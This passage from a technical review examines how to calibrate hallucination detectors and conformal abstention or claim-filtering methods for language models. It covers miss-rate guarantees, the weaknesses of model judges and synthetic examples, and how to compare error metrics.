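An operator without real examples of misbehaviour can calibrate a detector on synthetic examples. In one test, *The Semantic Illusion* (2025) created hallucinations by swapping answers between questions and calibrated its detector on them. The resulting bound covers future swapped answers. It extends to real hallucinations only if, at every threshold, the share of real hallucinations scoring below it is no larger than the share of swapped answers. Synthetic examples should therefore be at least as hard to detect as real ones. Swapped answers seem a poor choice, because the paper uses them as a sanity check and expects them to be easy to detect.

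A red team, a group that plays the attacker, can produce more realistic cases. *Facade* (2024) describes an insider-threat detector whose developers measured its detection rate on a simulated attack. A guarantee calibrated on such an exercise would depend on real attackers behaving like the red team.

One red-team exercise can also leave hundreds of recorded events, but events from the same attack resemble each other and don't count as independent examples. *Facade* did not need to catch every event, because a single detection would start an investigation that could uncover the rest. An operator who likewise needs to catch only one event per attack could calibrate on the highest score in each attack. For a 5% miss rate, even the average guarantee would then require at least 19 separate attacks.

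### Labels from a model acting as judge

Many studies of hallucination use a second language model, or judge, to label the answers. *CHORD* (2026), for example, uses a judge because word overlap can reject a correct answer with unusual wording and accept a fluent wrong one. An operator can calibrate on answers the judge labels as hallucinations, but the bound then covers only the kinds the judge recognizes.

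Suppose the judge overlooks 20% of hallucinations and makes no other errors. Calibration with a 5% target keeps the miss rate at 5% among the hallucinations that the judge recognizes. If the detector misses all the others, the true miss rate is

$$0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 0.05 = 0.24$$

or 24%. In general, if the judge overlooks a share $u$, the true miss rate can be as high as $u + (1-u)\alpha$. An operator who cannot rule out this worst case cannot guarantee a miss rate below $u$, however low the target.

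The true rate would stay at 5% if the detector caught the overlooked hallucinations as often as the recognized ones. We could expect this if the recognized hallucinations were a random sample of all hallucinations. Positive-unlabelled learning, a branch of machine learning in which only some of the positive cases have labels, has the same assumption about its labelled cases. *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2024) is about checking whether it holds.

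A judge and an unsupervised detector are unlikely to miss errors independently. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges accept wrong answers when they would have made the same mistake, especially when the two models come from the same provider or family. A misconception shared by many models will often get past the judge. The model being checked will also repeat it consistently, so its semantic entropy will be close to 0 and a detector that relies on semantic entropy will miss it too.

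The share of hallucinations that judges overlook varies widely. In *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), a judge that looked for made-up elements in code overlooked 7% of the hallucinations that humans had labelled. In *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025), the best of six models overlooked 28% of hallucinations in real conversations. *Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions* (2026) reports that GPT judges overlooked 90.7% of hallucinations in replies from mental-health chatbots. For each figure, the table shows the highest possible true miss rate when the operator calibrates for 5%.

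| Material | Overlooked by the judge | Highest possible miss rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Computer code | 7% | 12% |
| Real conversations | 28% | 31% |
| Mental-health chatbots | 91% | 91% |

A judge can also label acceptable answers as hallucinations. According to the human labels, 11% of the answers that the code judge labelled as hallucinations were not hallucinations. If these mistaken cases score like other acceptable answers, and lower than every real hallucination, the 5% threshold falls among their scores. The detector then misses no real hallucinations of the kind the judge recognizes, but it flags about 55% of acceptable answers, even though its score separates the two groups perfectly.

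Random labelling errors are generally less dangerous than systematic ones. *SCOPE* (2026), a method for deciding when to trust a judge's comparison of two answers, stayed within its 10% error limit when its developers flipped up to 20% of the calibration labels at random. It became more cautious, and at 20% it often accepted almost no judgments. Einbinder, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction is Robust to Label Noise*, likewise found that random errors made conformal methods more cautious in image classification. But when they relabelled cases from a rare class as the most common class, the method covered the true label less often. A judge that accepts hallucinations as correct answers makes this kind of systematic error. Einbinder and colleagues also proved that for any labelling noise, there is some score for which the noise lowers coverage.

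Adding more judges helps less when their errors are correlated. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. Ten such judges provide about as much information as 3.5 independent ones ($10/(1 + 9 \times 0.21)$). A vote among them also cannot correct a mistake they all make.

Another remedy is to let the judge abstain. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) uses human labels to set an uncertainty threshold so that at most a chosen share of the judge's verdicts are wrong, but this does not limit the share of hallucinations the judge misses to the same level. If 5% of 1,000 verdicts are wrong and 100 of the answers are hallucinations, all 50 wrong verdicts could be missed hallucinations, half of the total. The operator also gets no verdict on the answers where the judge abstains, which are likely to be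 the difficult ones.

Human labels also contain errors. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) had two people re-examine cases where models disagreed with the original human labels for hallucinations in summaries. The two reviewers often sided with the models, and agreed with each other only 83% to 87% of the time. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that error rates measured against imperfect human labels show how often a judge disagrees with the annotator, not how often it is wrong. Its correction requires known human error rates and assumes that the human and the judge err independently on cases with the same true label.

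### Unlabelled traffic with a known base rate

*Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees* (Liu, Garrepalli et al., 2018) gives a way to bound misses without labelling any individual case of misbehaviour. Its example is a survey of freshwater insects in which some specimens belong to species the classifier has never seen. The method requires clean data, a sample of unlabelled traffic, and the base rate $\pi$ of misbehaviour in that traffic.

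Let $F_0(t)$, $F_m(t)$ and $F_a(t)$ be the shares of clean cases, traffic and misbehaving cases that score at most $t$. Traffic is a mixture of acceptable and misbehaving cases, so $F_m = (1-\pi)F_0 + \pi F_a$, and therefore

$$F_a(t) = \frac{F_m(t) - (1-\pi)F_0(t)}{\pi}$$

The miss rate of a detector that raises an alarm above $t$ is the share of misbehaving cases that score at most $t$. If 10% of traffic is misbehaviour, and 90% of clean cases and 82% of all traffic score at most $t$, the miss rate is $(0.82 - 0.9 \times 0.9)/0.1$, or 10%. The operator chooses the highest threshold at which the estimated miss rate is low enough.

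Dividing by the base rate magnifies any sampling error. If the operator measures 83% instead of 82%, the estimated miss rate doubles to 20%. For a target $q$ and an allowance $\epsilon$ for sampling error, Liu and colleagues proved that the true miss rate is at most $q + \epsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$ if each of the two samples has size

$$n > \frac{1}{2} \ln\left(\frac{2}{1-\sqrt{1-\delta}}\right) \left(\frac{1}{\epsilon}\right)^2 \left(\frac{2-\pi}{\pi}\right)^2$$

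With $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ both at 5%, this requires about 315,000 cases in each sample at a base rate of 10%, and 35 million at a base rate of 1%. If $q$ is also 5%, the miss rate is guaranteed to be at most 10%, and 29 labelled misbehaving cases would be enough for the same guarantee.

The formula is loose, but small samples did produce miss rates above the target in simulations. With a 2% target and a base rate of 1%, the average miss rate was 29% with 100 cases in each sample and 7% with 10,000. At a base rate of 10%, it was 2.5% with 10,000 cases.

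The base rate must also be accurate. In the example above, an operator who believed it was 9% would calculate a miss rate of 1.1% instead of the true 10%. An overestimate is safe as long as misbehaviour tends to score higher than acceptable cases, but it can cause many more false alarms. In tests on six standard datasets, overestimates of at most one percentage point raised the false-alarm rate by 1 to 34 points.

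The method also assumes that the clean data matches the acceptable part of the traffic. If it doesn't, the method counts any difference between them as misbehaviour. The distribution of misbehaviour must also be stable, so Liu and colleagues rule out using the method against adversaries.

The base rate can be estimated from the same unlabelled data, but only if no part of the misbehaviour looks like acceptable cases, a condition that *Class Proportion Estimation with Application to Multiclass Anomaly Rejection* (2013) calls irreducibility. Suppose that 10% of traffic is hallucinated and a fifth of those answers look exactly like correct ones. The data is then identical to traffic with a base rate of 8%, so the estimate will be 8%, which is too low and therefore errs in the unsafe direction. *Rethinking Class-Prior Estimation for Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2020) adds that the condition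 fails whenever every case could belong to either class.

A judge can help estimate the base rate if the operator knows how often the judge errs. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, use a small set of human labels to measure the judge's error rates and then correct its verdicts on a much larger set. If the judge flags 3% of all traffic, including 80% of misbehaviour and 2% of acceptable cases, the base rate is $(0.03-0.02)/(0.80-0.02)$, or 1.3%. If it flags only 1% of acceptable cases, the base rate is 2.5%. Their test allows for uncertainty in these error rates, so it can provide the upper limit on the base rate that Liu and colleagues' method needs.

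But measuring how much misbehaviour the judge recognizes requires labelled misbehaviour, and not only from cases the detector has flagged. *Towards Improved Anomaly Detection for Cloud Cybersecurity via Graph Neural Networks* (2026) could not estimate misses because only flagged events were reviewed, and it recommends regularly checking a random sample of the rest. An operator who relies on human labels alone needs nearly 400 misbehaving cases in a random sample to estimate the base rate to within a tenth of its value at 95% confidence. With that many cases, the operator could calibrate the threshold directly, without the base rate.

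## What do the bounds cost for hallucination detectors?

Labelled examples of hallucination are easier to collect than those of most other misbehaviour, so an operator can often calibrate a detector on them directly and bound its miss rate. However, the threshold that meets this bound may also cause false alarms. In published experiments, the false-alarm rate at that threshold ranges from 0% to 100%, depending on which score the detector uses and where the hallucinations came from.

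### A detector calibrated on known hallucinations

Debu Sinha calibrated such a detector in *The Semantic Illusion*. It checks replies that a model bases on documents from a search system, a set-up known as retrieval-augmented generation. A reply counts as a hallucination if the documents don't support it. The detector averages three scores, none of which needs labelled hallucinations:

1. An embedding model turns the reply $r$ and each document $d$ into vectors $\phi(r)$ and $\phi(d)$, which point in similar directions when the texts have similar content. The score is $1 - \max_d \cos(\phi(r), \phi(d))$, so it is low if the reply resembles at least one document.
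2. An entailment model estimates the probability that a document implies a given sentence $r_j$ of the reply. The score is $1 - \min_j \max_d P(d \text{ implies } r_j)$, so a single unsupported sentence is enough to make it high.
3. The last score is the share of content words in the reply that don't resemble any word in the documents.

Sinha used only hallucinated replies to set the threshold for a 5% miss rate, with 595 calibration cases for Natural Questions and 629 for HaluEval. The other two datasets were smaller, with 300 replies in RAGTruth and 238 in WikiBio.

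| Dataset | Source of the hallucinations | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Natural Questions | Answers swapped between questions | 4.2% | 0% |
| HaluEval | ChatGPT | 5.5% | 100% |
| RAGTruth | Six language models | 5.5% | 88% |
| WikiBio | GPT-3 | 3.5% | 50% |

The miss rate was close to its target every time, but on HaluEval the detector flagged every correct answer. The WikiBio figure is very uncertain because about 92% of those texts contain hallucinations, which leaves at most 19 acceptable ones. With 19 cases, a measured rate of 50% is compatible with a true rate from about 30% to 70%.

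Sinha states a weaker guarantee than the method provides. The stated guarantee is that "if the reply is a hallucination, the detector raises an alarm" holds with probability at least 95%. This conditional is true of every acceptable reply, so the guarantee limits only the share of all replies that are missed hallucinations. If 5% of replies are hallucinations, a detector that never raises an alarm satisfies it. But because the calibration set contains only hallucinations, the rank argument also bounds the miss rate, the share of hallucinations that the detector misses. This bound is slightly above 5% because Sinha rounds $\alpha(n+1)$ up instead of down, but with 595 cases the difference is negligible (30/596, or 5.03%).

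### Why a valid bound can be useless

The threshold is calibrated so that about 5% of hallucinations score below it, and the detector flags every reply that scores above it, including acceptable ones. On Natural Questions, hallucinations scored 0.49 on average and correct answers 0.11, and a threshold of 0.474 separated them completely. On HaluEval, the averages were 0.33 and 0.30, and the threshold had to drop to 0.060 to catch 95% of hallucinations. Every correct answer scored above 0.060, so the detector flagged all of them too.

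When Sinha relaxed the target on HaluEval, the detector caught 81% of hallucinations but flagged 90% of correct answers. Random scores that caught the same share of hallucinations would have flagged only 81% of correct answers. The lowest-scoring hallucinations evidently stayed closer to the documents than most correct answers did. This fits Sinha's manual check of 30 HaluEval hallucinations, 87% of which were subtle rewordings or plausible inferences from the source.

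Two of Sinha's explanations don't fit the numbers. Sinha says the direction of the score reverses on WikiBio, but hallucinations averaged higher than faithful texts on both datasets, with a wider gap on WikiBio (0.162 against 0.066). Sinha also attributes false alarms to the overlap between the two distributions, but the detector flagged every correct answer on HaluEval, where the reported overlap was 28%, and half of the faithful texts on WikiBio, where it was 68%. Overlap across the whole range is a poor guide to the false alarm rate because the threshold depends only on the lowest-scoring hallucinations.

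Even a score that ranks cases well can be expensive. If the scores of hallucinations and acceptable replies both follow bell curves with the same spread, the false-alarm rate at a 5% miss rate is

$$\Phi\left(1.645 - \sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUROC})\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

| AUROC | False-alarm rate at a 5% miss rate |
|---:|---:|
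| 0.79 | 69% |
| 0.90 | 43% |
| 0.95 | 25% |
| 0.98 | 10% |
| 0.99 | 5% |

The first row is the average that Farquhar and colleagues reported for semantic entropy. This estimate of the trade-off depends on the bell curves, but the bound on misses holds without them.

### Synthetic and natural hallucinations

A language model wrote the HaluEval hallucinations on request, though Sinha describes them as real because a model wrote them. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, distinguish such examples from those that arise when a model is trying to answer correctly. They fine-tuned a small model, Mistral 7B, to recognize hallucinations. They report that it missed 0.7% of the hallucinations in HaluEval, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, and 30% of the natural hallucinations in RAGTruth, with a false-alarm rate of 9%.

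HaluEval is therefore very hard for similarity scores and very easy for a trained classifier. Hallucinations written on request seem to have a recognizable style, which a classifier can learn but a comparison with the source doesn't detect. Neither result is a good guide to how well these methods detect natural hallucinations.

*Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested several judges on two datasets of fabricated facts. In one, GPT-4o had inserted the fabrications into replies. In the other, human annotators had found them in ordinary replies from ChatGPT and Llama. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol missed 8% of the inserted fabrications and 41% of the natural ones, and its false-alarm rate was 7% on the first dataset and 22% on the second. A cheaper model from Perplexity missed 8% of the inserted fabrications and 56% of the natural ones. An operator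 who had tested the Perplexity model only on inserted fabrications would have underestimated its miss rate on natural ones by a factor of seven. The labels may explain part of the gap, because the natural dataset also counts subjective and unverifiable claims as hallucinations.

Sinha's thresholds show the same danger. If HaluEval scores roughly follow a bell curve, the threshold calibrated on swapped answers would miss about 84% of HaluEval's hallucinations.

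Synthetic examples can still help build a score. In *HalluPeer*, Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026) inserted false claims into peer reviews of scientific papers and trained a detector on them. The detector caught every hallucination that experts had marked in authentic reviews. An operator would still need natural hallucinations to set such a detector's threshold.

### Similarity scores and reasoning judges

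Sinha also asked a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to judge each HaluEval answer as faithful or hallucinated. Its false-alarm rate was 7%, compared with 100% for the similarity detector, and Sinha concludes that the task is solvable through reasoning. But the judge caught only 67% of hallucinations, while the similarity detector had to catch 95%. The similarity detector's false-alarm rate was still about 78%, far above the judge's, when its threshold was raised so that it also caught 67%.

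The judge's advantage does not extend to a 5% miss rate. It answered with a single word, so the operator has no threshold to lower. To catch 95% of hallucinations, the operator would have to flag a random 85% of the answers the judge passed, which would raise the false-alarm rate to 86%. Another of Sinha's detectors, which combined two entailment models, caught 93% of hallucinations with a false-alarm rate of 57%. Using random flags to bring the judge to 93% would raise its false-alarm rate to about 81%, so on these results entailment reached a low miss rate with fewer false alarms.

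Later results for stronger judges on RAGTruth allow a fairer comparison because several detectors had miss rates close to 5%. The false-alarm rates in the middle two rows are calculated from the precision, recall and accuracy that Chen and colleagues report.

| Detector | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Sinha's similarity and entailment scores | 5.5% | 88% |
| SelfCheckGPT with GPT-4-mini | 6% | 77% |
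| Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judge, optimized prompt | 4% | 36% |
| GPT-6 Sol as judge | 6% | 29% |

SelfCheckGPT samples several replies and checks whether they agree with the original reply. The two judges compare the reply with the source and raise less than half as many false alarms at a similar miss rate.

Only Sinha chose a threshold to meet a target miss rate, so the other rows are measurements without a guarantee. The samples also differ, because Chen and colleagues used only the question-answering part of RAGTruth. Their optimized prompt drew on labelled mistakes. With a prompt that used no examples, the same judge had a miss rate of 14% and a false-alarm rate of 20%. GPT-6 Sol received only a definition of the error to look for, so it counts as an unsupervised detector.

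If one reply in ten is a hallucination, about one in four of GPT-6 Sol's alarms would be correct. With the similarity scores, one in nine would be correct, which is barely better than picking replies at random. A false-alarm rate of 29% is too high for blocking replies automatically, but it could be acceptable if an alarm only triggers a second check.

The same judge does much worse on other kinds of error. Liu, Xue and colleagues found that GPT-6 Sol missed 31% of contradictions inserted into documents and 63% of contradictions in chains of reasoning. With no source to compare against, it missed 17% of factual errors in ordinary replies and flagged 48% of acceptable replies. Judges do better on code. In *Delulu* (2026), which pairs correct code completions with hallucinated ones, judges missed 6% to 28% of the hallucinations, and the best six flagged at most 7% of the correct completions.

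### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy and similar scores have particular trouble achieving low miss rates because models often repeat the same wrong answer. Darshan, A and colleagues (2026), in *The Detectability Gap*, asked models each question three times. For Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, at least two of the three wrong answers agreed in 59% to 77% of hallucinations. A score based on disagreement ranked these cases no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.40 to 0.55. This result is partly circular, since agreement was used both to define the group and to compute the score. But the repeated errors were still harder to detect with scores that instead measured how much the wording or meaning of the full replies varied.

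If 60% of hallucinations are repeated errors, a detector with a 5% miss rate can miss at most one in twelve of those errors, even if it catches every other hallucination. If it does no better than chance at ranking repeated errors above correct answers, it must then flag about 92% of correct answers.

A detector with a good AUROC can still fail to separate many right answers from wrong ones. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.84 for semantic entropy on trivia questions with Qwen3 4B, but many of the model's answers, both right and wrong, had a semantic entropy of almost 0, so no threshold could separate them. A probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations, gave these answers different scores, and combining it with semantic entropy generally improved detection. The probe needs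 labelled answers for training, so the combined detector is no longer unsupervised.

### Probes trained on labelled hallucinations

In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognize invented names, dates, citations and similar details while the model is writing. They tested a simple linear probe and a stronger version that also trains small additions to the model's layers. The table gives miss rates for Llama 3.3 70B with the false-alarm rate fixed at 10%.

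| Score | Trivia questions | Long factual replies | Long medical replies |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Semantic entropy | 45% | 61% | 74% |
| Linear probe | 14% | 35% | 35% |
| Stronger probe | 5% | 28% | 29% |

On trivia questions, the stronger probe reaches a 5% miss rate with a false-alarm rate many operators could accept. The probe is much less effective on long replies. Its AUROC there is 0.90, and the bell-curve formula suggests that a 5% miss rate would mean a false-alarm rate of about 42%. The same formula correctly predicts the 28% in the table, so the estimate is probably close.

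For long replies, the rates also apply to single details, so a reply with many details has many chances to raise a false alarm. An operator who wants a bound for whole replies should calibrate on the highest score in each reply.

Claude 4 Sonnet with web search produced the labels in this experiment. In a test with planted errors, it found 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of unchanged details. If it overlooks natural errors equally often, a threshold calibrated on its labels to miss 5% of errors could actually miss up to 23% of them.

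Whether probes are worth the effort of labelling data may depend on the model. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) tested models of up to 7 billion parameters and found that scores based on the model's output confidence had a higher AUROC than probes for all six models with more than 410 million parameters. Obeso and colleagues' results on trivia questions are consistent with this. For Llama 3.1 8B, the entropy of the model's next-word probabilities, which requires no labels, had an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.92 for the linear probe. For the 70B model, the AUROC was 0.84 for entropy and 0.95 for the probe.

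### Judges with an adjustable threshold

An operator can calibrate a judge only if it provides a graded score. Asking a general-purpose model for a probability is of limited help. Liu, Xue and colleagues found that GPT-6 Sol gave at least 90% confidence to 88% of its verdicts, including 69% of its wrong ones. Many missed hallucinations therefore have nearly the same score as correct answers, so adjusting the threshold does little to separate them.

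*ConformalGuard* (2026) reports a similar problem with language models that classify phishing emails. The models' scores took so few distinct values that calibration made almost no difference at low false-alarm rates. Averaging repeated verdicts from GPT-4o gave finer-grained scores and a better trade-off between false alarms and missed phishing emails. The same approach should work for hallucinations, although each check would require several model calls.

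Decision models are cheaper. They choose among fixed verdicts and return a probability for each, without writing text. Liu, Xue and colleagues tested Perplexity's decision model on RAGTruth with the default threshold of 50%, and it missed 31% of hallucinations with a false-alarm rate of 3%. By their figures, it cost about 3 cents per thousand replies, compared with about $4 for GPT-6 Sol. A lower threshold would catch more hallucinations, but how many false alarms it would add depends on the hallucinations that are hardest to find. The model caught 96% of replies with three or more marked errors but 57% of those with one, while GPT-6 Sol caught 91% of those with one.

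The wording of the question matters too. In *Just Ask Jev* (2026), another decision model had an AUROC of 0.79 on RAGTruth with a generic question and 0.88 with one specifically about faithfulness to the source. By the bell-curve estimate, that change would reduce the false-alarm rate at a 5% miss rate from about 70% to about 50%. An operator who tries several questions must choose among them before looking at the calibration set, because the rank argument holds only if the calibration cases did not influence the choice of score.

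## What do conformal abstention methods guarantee about generated text?

Conformal abstention methods withhold an answer that a hallucination detector flags, or delete its suspicious parts. Their guarantee usually limits how often users receive wrong text, rather than the miss rate, which is the share of the model's errors that the detector fails to catch. A system can keep wrong answers below 5% of prompts and still let through half of the model's errors, or all of them if the model is wrong on fewer than 5% of prompts.

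### Withholding answers that the model does not repeat

Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, have a system say "I don't know" when the model's answers to the same question disagree. The version they tested works as follows:

1. The model answers the question once without randomness, and ten more times with random sampling switched on.
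2. The same model rates from 0 to 10 how similar each of the ten extra answers is to the first one, given the question.
3. The score is the number of extra answers whose rating doesn't exceed a cut-off. It is 0 if all ten agree with the first answer and 10 if none do.
4. If the score is above a threshold $t$, the system abstains. Otherwise it gives the first answer.

The rating prompt includes the question because the similarity of two answers depends on it. If the question is when someone could have visited a library, "1pm to 4pm" and a long explanation that reaches the same hours are the same answer. In a variant that uses less compute, the model sees all ten extra answers in one prompt and is asked how many match.

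The steps so far need no labels, but to choose $t$ the operator needs $n$ questions with reference answers. The loss on a question is 1 if the system answers wrongly, and 0 if it answers correctly or abstains. Abstaining on more questions can never increase this loss, so the operator can set $t$ by conformal risk control, as with known hallucinations. Here, though, $n$ counts all questions, including those the model answers correctly. With 999 questions and a target of 5%, the system may answer at most 49 of them wrongly. The method bounds the probability that a new question gets a wrong answer, averaged over calibration sets.

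Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues tested the system with Google's Gemini Pro on Temporal Sequences, a set of puzzles about people's schedules. With 3,200 calibration questions and a target error rate of 10%, it answered 6.5% of new questions wrongly and abstained on 11.2%. A system that used the probability of the answer's text as its score answered 8.4% wrongly and abstained on 21.9%. This advantage disappeared on TriviaQA, where answers are short.

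The measured error rates depend on how the experiment graded answers. Many of the puzzle answers were long, so a language model compared them with the reference answers. A manual check of 100 of these comparisons found four mistakes. By the paper's calculation, the true error rate could be up to five percentage points above the measured one. A target of 10% could then allow wrong answers to up to 15% of questions.

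### Three ways to count the same errors

Suppose a model is wrong on 100 of 1,000 prompts. An abstention system withholds 200 answers and gives the other 800, of which 40 are wrong.

| Error rate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---:|---:|
| Wrong answers per prompt | 40 / 1,000 | 4% |
| Wrong answers among answers given | 40 / 800 | 5% |
| Miss rate | 40 / 100 | 40% |

A company could truthfully advertise that this system gives wrong answers to only 4% of prompts, even though it lets through 40% of the model's errors.

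With $\mu$ for the base rate of wrong answers, the first and last rows are related by

$$P(\text{answered and wrong}) = \mu \times P(\text{answered} \mid \text{wrong})$$

where the last factor is the miss rate. If a method keeps the left side below $\alpha$, then

$$\text{miss rate} \le \frac{\alpha}{\mu}$$

With a base rate $\mu$ of 10% and a target $\alpha$ of 5%, the miss rate can be as high as 50%. If the method instead limits the error rate among the answers given, and the system answers a share $p$ of prompts, the miss rate is at most $\alpha p/\mu$. For $p = 0.8$ this bound is 40%, which the system in the example reaches.

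When $\alpha$ is at least $\mu$, the miss rate has no bound, as with Sinha's guarantee. The same target therefore gives a weaker guarantee about misses as models improve.

The experiment on schedule puzzles shows that the miss rate, the share of the model's wrong answers that reach the user, can be much higher than the share of all questions answered wrongly. One rule that Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues tried, calibrated on only ten questions, gave wrong answers to 12.3% of new questions, so the model's base rate must have been at least about that high. If it was 12.3%, a target of 10% of all questions limits the miss rate only to 81%. The measured rate of 6.5% of all questions would mean that about half of the model's wrong answers reached the user.

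*When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) gives a more recent example, without a conformal guarantee. Its system abstained on 12.3% of multiple-choice questions, which reduced wrong answers by 4.2 percentage points, or 32%, compared with ordinary step-by-step prompting. These figures imply that wrong answers fell from about 13% to 9% of questions. Ordinary prompting had given wrong answers to only 31% of the questions on which the system abstained.

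An operator who knows the base rate can choose $\alpha$ to get the miss rate they want. For a 5% miss rate and a base rate of 10%, $\alpha$ has to be 0.5%. Conformal risk control then requires at least 199 labelled prompts, about 20 of which will have wrong answers. Calibrating on wrong answers alone requires 19 of them, so setting $\alpha$ from the base rate saves no labelling. An operator who overestimates the base rate also gets a weaker bound than intended. If the true base rate is 5% instead of 10%, the miss rate can reach 10%.

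*FactTest* (2024) directly bounds the miss rate, the conditional probability of classifying a hallucination as truthful. Calibration on known hallucinations controls this error. The published version reports that abstention improved accuracy by more than 40% and that the method works with any number of human-labelled samples. But with very few known hallucinations, a valid rule that uses only the order of the scores must also withhold many correct answers, as Luo and colleagues proved for warning systems.

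### Deleting doubtful claims

Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, split a reply into separate claims and delete the doubtful ones, so that a biography with one wrong date can keep its correct text. GPT-4 wrote the replies, split them and merged the remaining claims back into text. For their main score, GPT-4 also wrote five alternative replies and counted how many contained each claim. Claims that appear in fewer of these replies count as more doubtful.

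Calibration needs one number for each calibration reply. Let $m_i$ be the suspicion score of the least suspicious false claim in reply $i$, or infinity if the reply has no false claims. To remove every false claim from that reply, the filter must delete all claims that score $m_i$ or more. The operator sorts these numbers, sets $k$ to $\alpha(n+1)$ rounded down, and deletes every claim in a new reply that scores at least $m_{(k)}$. A false claim survives only if the new reply's own number is below $m_{(k)}$. By the rank argument,

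$$P(\text{at least one false claim remains}) \le \frac{k}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

The probability is per prompt, and an empty reply counts as correct. The guarantee also assumes that merging the claims doesn't add or change any.

Mohri and Hashimoto found many errors in crowd workers' labels, so they checked the claims themselves for 50 prompts from each of three datasets. On biographies, about a quarter of GPT-4's original replies were free of false claims. Filtering raised this share to about 80% and kept around half of the claims. In one biography of a Canadian journalist, filtering removed his date of birth and his supposed award nominations but kept his employer and the subjects of his books.

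Here the limit per prompt also gives a useful limit on misses, because errors were common. If 75% of replies contain a false claim and the target is 20%, then at most 27% of those replies can still contain one after filtering. Errors were less common on ordinary questions. Mohri and Hashimoto report that filtering raised the share of fully correct replies from 78% to 93%, so about a third of the faulty replies remained faulty.

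Each of the 1,000 trials used half of the 50 prompts for calibration and the other half for testing. Across trials, the share of correct replies had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points. Some of this spread comes from testing on only 25 prompts, but an operator who calibrates once on 25 prompts could easily miss the target.

Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, found two further problems with the filter. It met its target on average but made more errors on biographies of obscure people, about whom the model probably had less training data. It also deleted too much. For example, GPT-3.5 wrote several sentences when asked how often people need a shingles vaccine, and a filter with a 90% guarantee removed nearly all of them.

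To even out the errors, Cherian and colleagues let the threshold depend on features of the prompt, such as its topic. They fit the threshold to the numbers $m_i$ with an asymmetric penalty. For a target error rate of 10%, the penalty for a threshold that is too lenient is nine times the penalty for one that is too strict by the same amount. The best fit then has an error rate of 10% within each group that the features identify, as well as overall. On biographies, the method kept more claims about well-known people and fewer about obscure ones.

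One way to delete fewer claims is to learn a weighted combination of four scores that keeps as many claims as possible. At a 90% guarantee on medical questions, this combination kept 39% of claims on average, compared with 24% for Mohri and Hashimoto's frequency score. Learning the weights requires labelled claims, so the detector is no longer unsupervised.

The other was to let the level of the guarantee vary. The system estimates the level that would preserve at least 70% of a reply's claims and reports it to the user. For the vaccine question, it kept almost the whole reply and reported a 63% probability that nothing in it was false. Most reported probabilities were between 50% and 85%, and they matched the measured frequencies well. A user can rely on the reported probability, but the system no longer keeps errors below a limit the operator sets.

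These methods still need better scores. On biographies, the available scores were so weak that Cherian and colleagues allowed up to three false claims per reply in their main results. Their labels also came from language models. In the medical experiment, GPT-3.5 checked its own claims against reference answers, and doctors had written those answers for only 201 of the questions. The guarantee therefore covers only the claims that the labelling model marks as false. The same applies to *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026), which used GPT-5 nano to label claims.

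By 2026, researchers were applying claim filters to systems that search for documents before answering. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) tested them on questions that require several pieces of evidence, using two models and three datasets. The table gives the range of results across the six combinations of model and dataset.

| Target | Replies with every claim supported | Claims kept | Replies with any text left |
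|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No filter | 56–76% | 100% | 100% |
| 90% | 89–91% | 20–60% | 32–78% |
| 95% | 96–97% | 4–31% | 10–51% |

The filter met its targets largely by returning nothing. If empty replies count as fully supported, as they do for Mohri and Hashimoto, we can learn little from the second column about the text users see. In the combination that left the fewest replies, only 9.7% of prompts got any text. Between 2.8% and 4.2% of all prompts got a reply with an unsupported claim, so 29% to 43% of the replies with text would contain one, far more than the 5% that a 95% target suggests.

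*Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (2026) avoids this ambiguity by also reporting support among non-empty answers. It studied agents that choose their own searches and found that stricter targets left fewer answers, but those answers were more reliable. The filter acts only after the search has finished, so it cannot send the agent back for better evidence.

Other recent work also moves away from a single threshold for all prompts. Ye, Pan and Li, in *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling*, point out that one threshold can protect too little on hard prompts and too much on easy ones. Their method adapts the threshold to the prompt and returns a set of candidate answers. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) instead rescales claim scores for each prompt.

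### Limiting errors among the answers given

*Conformal Alignment* (Gui, Jin and Ren, 2024) selects a subset of a model's outputs so that, on average, at most a share $\alpha$ of the selected outputs are unacceptable. The system releases these outputs unchanged and leaves the rest to human experts. The guarantee therefore covers the outputs that matter to a user, such as the machine-written X-ray reports that reach a doctor.

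They first train a small classifier on labelled outputs to predict whether an output is acceptable. Its inputs include semantic entropy and other measures of agreement among sampled answers. A separate calibration set of $n$ labelled outputs then gives each new output with suspicion score $s$ a p-value:

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{\text{unacceptable calibration outputs scoring at most } s\}}{n+1}$$

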